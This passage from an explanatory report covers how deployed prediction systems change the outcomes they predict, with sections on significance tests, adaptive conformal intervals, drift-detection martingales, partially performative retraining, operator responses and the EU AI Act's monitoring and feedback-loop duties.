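N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must exceed for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 30% and 40%, this is 3.841 × 0.91 / 0.02, or about 175 people per group. For rates of 30% and 31%, it is about 16,300.

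These numbers give only about even odds of detecting a real effect, although Gower-Winter and Krempl present them as the minimum for reliable detection. The formula sets the statistic's typical value equal to 3.841, so chance will push the statistic below that value, and the operator will miss the effect, about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many people.

| Outcome rates | Per group by the formula (about 50% chance of detection) | For an 80% chance | For a 90% chance |
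|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 175 | 357 | 478 |
| 30% and 35% | 674 | 1,380 | 1,840 |
| 30% and 31% | 16,300 | 33,300 | 44,500 |

For real data, the researchers used the Open Bandit Dataset, which records what shoppers clicked on ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. In part of the dataset, the site had placed each recommended item at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. The researchers treated left and right as the two "predictions" and a click as the outcome. Position significantly affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of repeated random samples of 100,000 records.

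This is a useful check that the method can find a small effect in real records, but a position on a page is not a prediction about a person. The paper's click rate of about 0.05% looks too low. Its test results imply roughly 400,000 records in the men's section, which would contain only about 200 clicks at that rate. But the researchers also analysed samples of 1,000 records, half of them clicks, and each sample would need 500 clicks.

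A negative result does not prove that predictions have no influence. If a pessimistic prediction raised the outcome rate from 30% to 40% for half of the people and lowered it to 20% for the rest, both groups in the test would average 30%, and the test would show no difference however large the sample. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can confirm an influence but cannot rule one out unless the influence is the same for everyone. The test also has to wait for the outcomes, which for a loan may take years.

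### Intervals that adjust after every outcome

An operator can keep intervals roughly honest without knowing why the data changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by tracking a single number, the level, which is the share of past errors that the next interval may leave out. A lower level gives a wider interval. For 90% coverage the level starts at 0.1, and after each outcome the method applies this rule:

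new level = old level + s × (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and s is the step size. With s = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

The guarantee holds because the level stays between about 0 and 1. If it falls below 0, the method gives an infinite interval, so the next outcome cannot miss and the level rises; if it goes above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must miss and the level falls. This forces the average miss rate towards 10% in the long run. After T cases, it differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + s) / (s × T), which is 181/T for this step size. That is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases but 18 points after 1,000. The proof requires no assumptions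 about where the data come from, so the guarantee holds even if people react to the intervals.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Intervals without the adjustment clearly failed at times for four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adjustment, average coverage over any two years stayed close to 90%, with deviations about as large as chance alone would produce.

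*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream. Long runs of misses are still possible. For example, an opponent could behave exactly as predicted 1,800 times in a row, which would raise the level from 0.1 to 1 and shrink the intervals to almost nothing. The opponent could then cause 223 misses in a row before the level fell below 0 and the intervals became infinite. The average miss rate over all 2,023 cases would be 11%, well within the guarantee.

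Few people could control every outcome like this, but the fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for months before taking its money followed a similar pattern, and would barely have changed the lender's average. A larger step size shortens such runs of misses. With s = 0.05 the longest is 23, but each miss moves the level by 4.5 percentage points, so the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow. The method also needs outcomes to arrive promptly. A lender that waits a year for each one would issue thousands of intervals before the first correction.

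### Betting that the data have changed

Conformal test martingales turn the same kind of error records into an alarm. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new case that something has changed. For each case, it calculates p, the share of past errors larger than the new one. A simple bet that errors have grown multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. An unusually large error with p = 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and an unusually small one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the stake stays the same on average.

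The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs. An operator who raises the alarm at 100 can therefore check after every case without accumulating false alarms. At the tourist board's first release, with attendance 2,000 above the forecast on average, the stake would typically reach 100 after about 16 markets. In practice, operators don't know in advance whether errors will grow or shrink, so they spread the stake over several bets and detect the change more slowly.

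The plain version also raises an alarm for harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. When it detects a mild shift, the main monitor gives more weight to the old records that resemble the new cases. In the paper's example of a sepsis model, the system adapts without an alarm if the hospital starts to see more young adults, who are well represented in the old records. It raises an alarm if the patients become much older than any in those records, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill. With the microbe, the inputs haven't shifted, so the operator knows that the link between features and outcomes has changed.

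This narrows the search but doesn't identify the cause. If doctors treated patients faster because of the sepsis score, that would change the link between features and outcomes, just as the microbe did. A mild change in which patients arrive might trigger no alarm, even if the hospital's own software caused it.

### Outside change and feedback together

An operator often faces both kinds of change at once. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models this by assuming that a share w of the data comes from a source the model does not affect, while the rest responds to the model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − w) × L × β / γ, where L × β / γ is the factor from the earlier convergence condition. If the model does not affect half of the data, retraining can converge even when people respond up to twice as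 strongly as the original condition allows.

Even when retraining converges, the forecast can still be wrong. Suppose that each extra thousand in the tourist board's forecast attracts another 1,500 visitors at half of the markets, but has no effect at the others because nobody there reads it. Retraining on the pooled records settles at a forecast of 16,000. The markets where people read the forecast then draw 28,000 visitors, and the others draw 4,000. The forecast is correct on average but off by 12,000 at every market. A board that kept separate records for the two kinds of market would notice this immediately.

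The outside source can also move, and the stable model moves with it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining grows with the distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore keeps up with slow outside change and fails when the change is fast and unpredictable. They illustrate this with the credit records of 30,000 people and simulated responses. When the outside part of the data jumped at random every round, losses were lower if that part faded quickly. When the outside part stayed fixed, losses were lowest if it made up all of the data, because there was then no feedback.

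They also compared updating the model after every record with collecting a growing batch of records before each release. They proved a better limit on the losses for batches, but they don't know whether updating after every record is actually worse or their proof overstates its losses.

### Changing people and learning about them

The more a system changes the people in its training sample, the less its operator can learn from them about everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on the sample that trained it, and this limit loosens as more people in the sample respond to the predictions.

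They illustrate it with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. Job centres want to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time so that they can offer those people training, and the training should make the prediction false. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had a change in at least one recorded feature 14 days later. They calculate with 95% confidence that the error of a model retrained on these people would rise by at most 0.30 when the model is applied to the population. A larger sample would hardly lower this bound, because only 0.01 of it comes from the limited sample size and the rest comes from the 3% whose records changed.

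A possible rise of 0.30 in logistic loss is large, since a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. But this is a worst case, and the real rise may be far smaller. The records also don't include any model's predictions from 2012, so people's features may have changed for reasons unrelated to predictions. Rodemann and colleagues present the study only as an illustration.

A second exercise simulated training between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people, starting with those at the highest risk, and assumed that everyone trained found a job. The limit loosened steadily as the programme grew. This justifies recording the effects carefully, but hardly training fewer people.

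Rodemann and colleagues advise keeping the model that was fitted before anyone responded, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond. This advice applies when an operator tries out a model on some people and then releases it to others, whose response is unknown. An operator who keeps serving the same population with the same model can instead recalibrate directly on fresh data from that population.

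### Choosing a response

Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix to help operators choose how far to intervene, based on the strength of a system's influence and the severity of its consequences. The options range from widening the interval to withdrawing the system, and operators can combine several.

**Widening the intervals** is the quickest response and doesn't require knowing the cause. If the tourist board kept its forecast at 4,000 while attendance averaged 6,000, it would reach 90% coverage with an interval of 4,000 plus or minus 3,280, twice the original width. The wider interval won't change visitors' behaviour again if they look only at the forecast, but wider margins do change how a self-driving car drives. Widening makes sense as a stopgap, as long as the interval is still narrow enough to be useful.

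Recalibrating on fresh data is the right way to handle an outside change. It also works for a change the system caused, provided the recalibrated predictions don't set off another large response. Recalibration takes more records when the response is stronger, and once L reaches 1, no method can guarantee useful intervals for every population. Before recalibrating, a hospital must decide whether its score should estimate risk with or without treatment.

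**Slowing the changes** helps when each update provokes a response that makes the next one overshoot, and limits on the size of updates can keep a path planner safe in the meantime. But an operator who updates slowly falls behind when outside conditions are changing. Suppose outside demand for the markets rises by 100 visitors with every new forecast, and each extra thousand in the forecast still attracts another 500. A board that adopts each new average in full ends up with forecasts 200 visitors too low, while a board that moves only halfway to it each time ends up 400 too low.

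**Reducing the system's influence** weakens the feedback itself. If the tourist board sent its first forecast to only half of its usual readers, and the response halved, attendance would average 5,000 instead of 6,000 and coverage would be 74% instead of 36%. A lender could reduce its model's influence by making the score one of several considerations in each decision. This makes sense when the influence is a side effect, but it would defeat the purpose of a readmission score, which a hospital buys to change what happens to patients.

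**Keeping a randomised slice** means permanently choosing the prediction or the decision at random for a small share of cases. Only this response keeps measuring the system's influence. A lender with 100,000 applicants a year could randomise 1% of them, with 500 in each of two groups. By the calculation above, it would have a 91% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 30% and 40%, but only about a 6% chance of detecting one between 30% and 31%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. A slice is justified when a wrong decision does little harm and the operator needs to know about effects large enough for the slice to detect, so it is not justified for a sepsis alert.

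Withdrawing the system is the last resort, for cases where it may be doing serious harm and the operator can neither correct it nor test it safely. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model at all if its influence is so subtle that only costly or unethical experiments could detect it. This seems too strict as a general rule, because an influence that is hard to detect is often small, but it is more convincing where even a small change in the outcome rate means deaths. Withdrawal doesn't immediately undo a system's effects. On the Chinese video platform that promoted sleep reminders, total use stayed higher for six weeks after the campaign ended. An operator also needs evidence of harm before withdrawing a system, because a drop in measured accuracy may mean that the system is preventing the outcomes it predicts.

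### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act limits how providers of high-risk AI systems, which include credit scores and many medical devices, can respond. Article 15(4), which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires them to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, meaning "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

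This duty applies only to systems that continue to learn after release, so it covers a score that retrains on its own results but not a fixed score that changes how doctors treat patients. The same article also requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, particularly those from interaction with people.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and analyse data on how a system performs in real use and check throughout its lifetime that it still meets the Act's requirements, according to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Post market monitoring*. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. None of these articles requires providers to find out whether the system itself caused a change in its data. A provider that tracked only accuracy could miss a harmful model whose accuracy had improved,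 like the one that withheld radiotherapy.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It amended *Article 113* to postpone the main high-risk requirements, including the duty on feedback loops.

| Duty | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience and feedback loops (Article 15) | Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
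| Resilience and feedback loops (Article 15) | Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* explains that the monitoring duties kept the Act's general starting date because the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* confirms this date for products in Section A of Annex I, whose providers must now start monitoring them earlier than the original Act required.

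Providers must already monitor whether their systems meet requirements that don't yet apply, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have also been postponed. It is therefore unclear how much the monitoring duty can achieve before December 2027. The European Commission had proposed dropping a planned standard format for monitoring plans, according to a document from the Austrian Parliament. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidance on the plans instead. The Commission could use that guidance to ask providers to separate the effects of their own systems from outside change.
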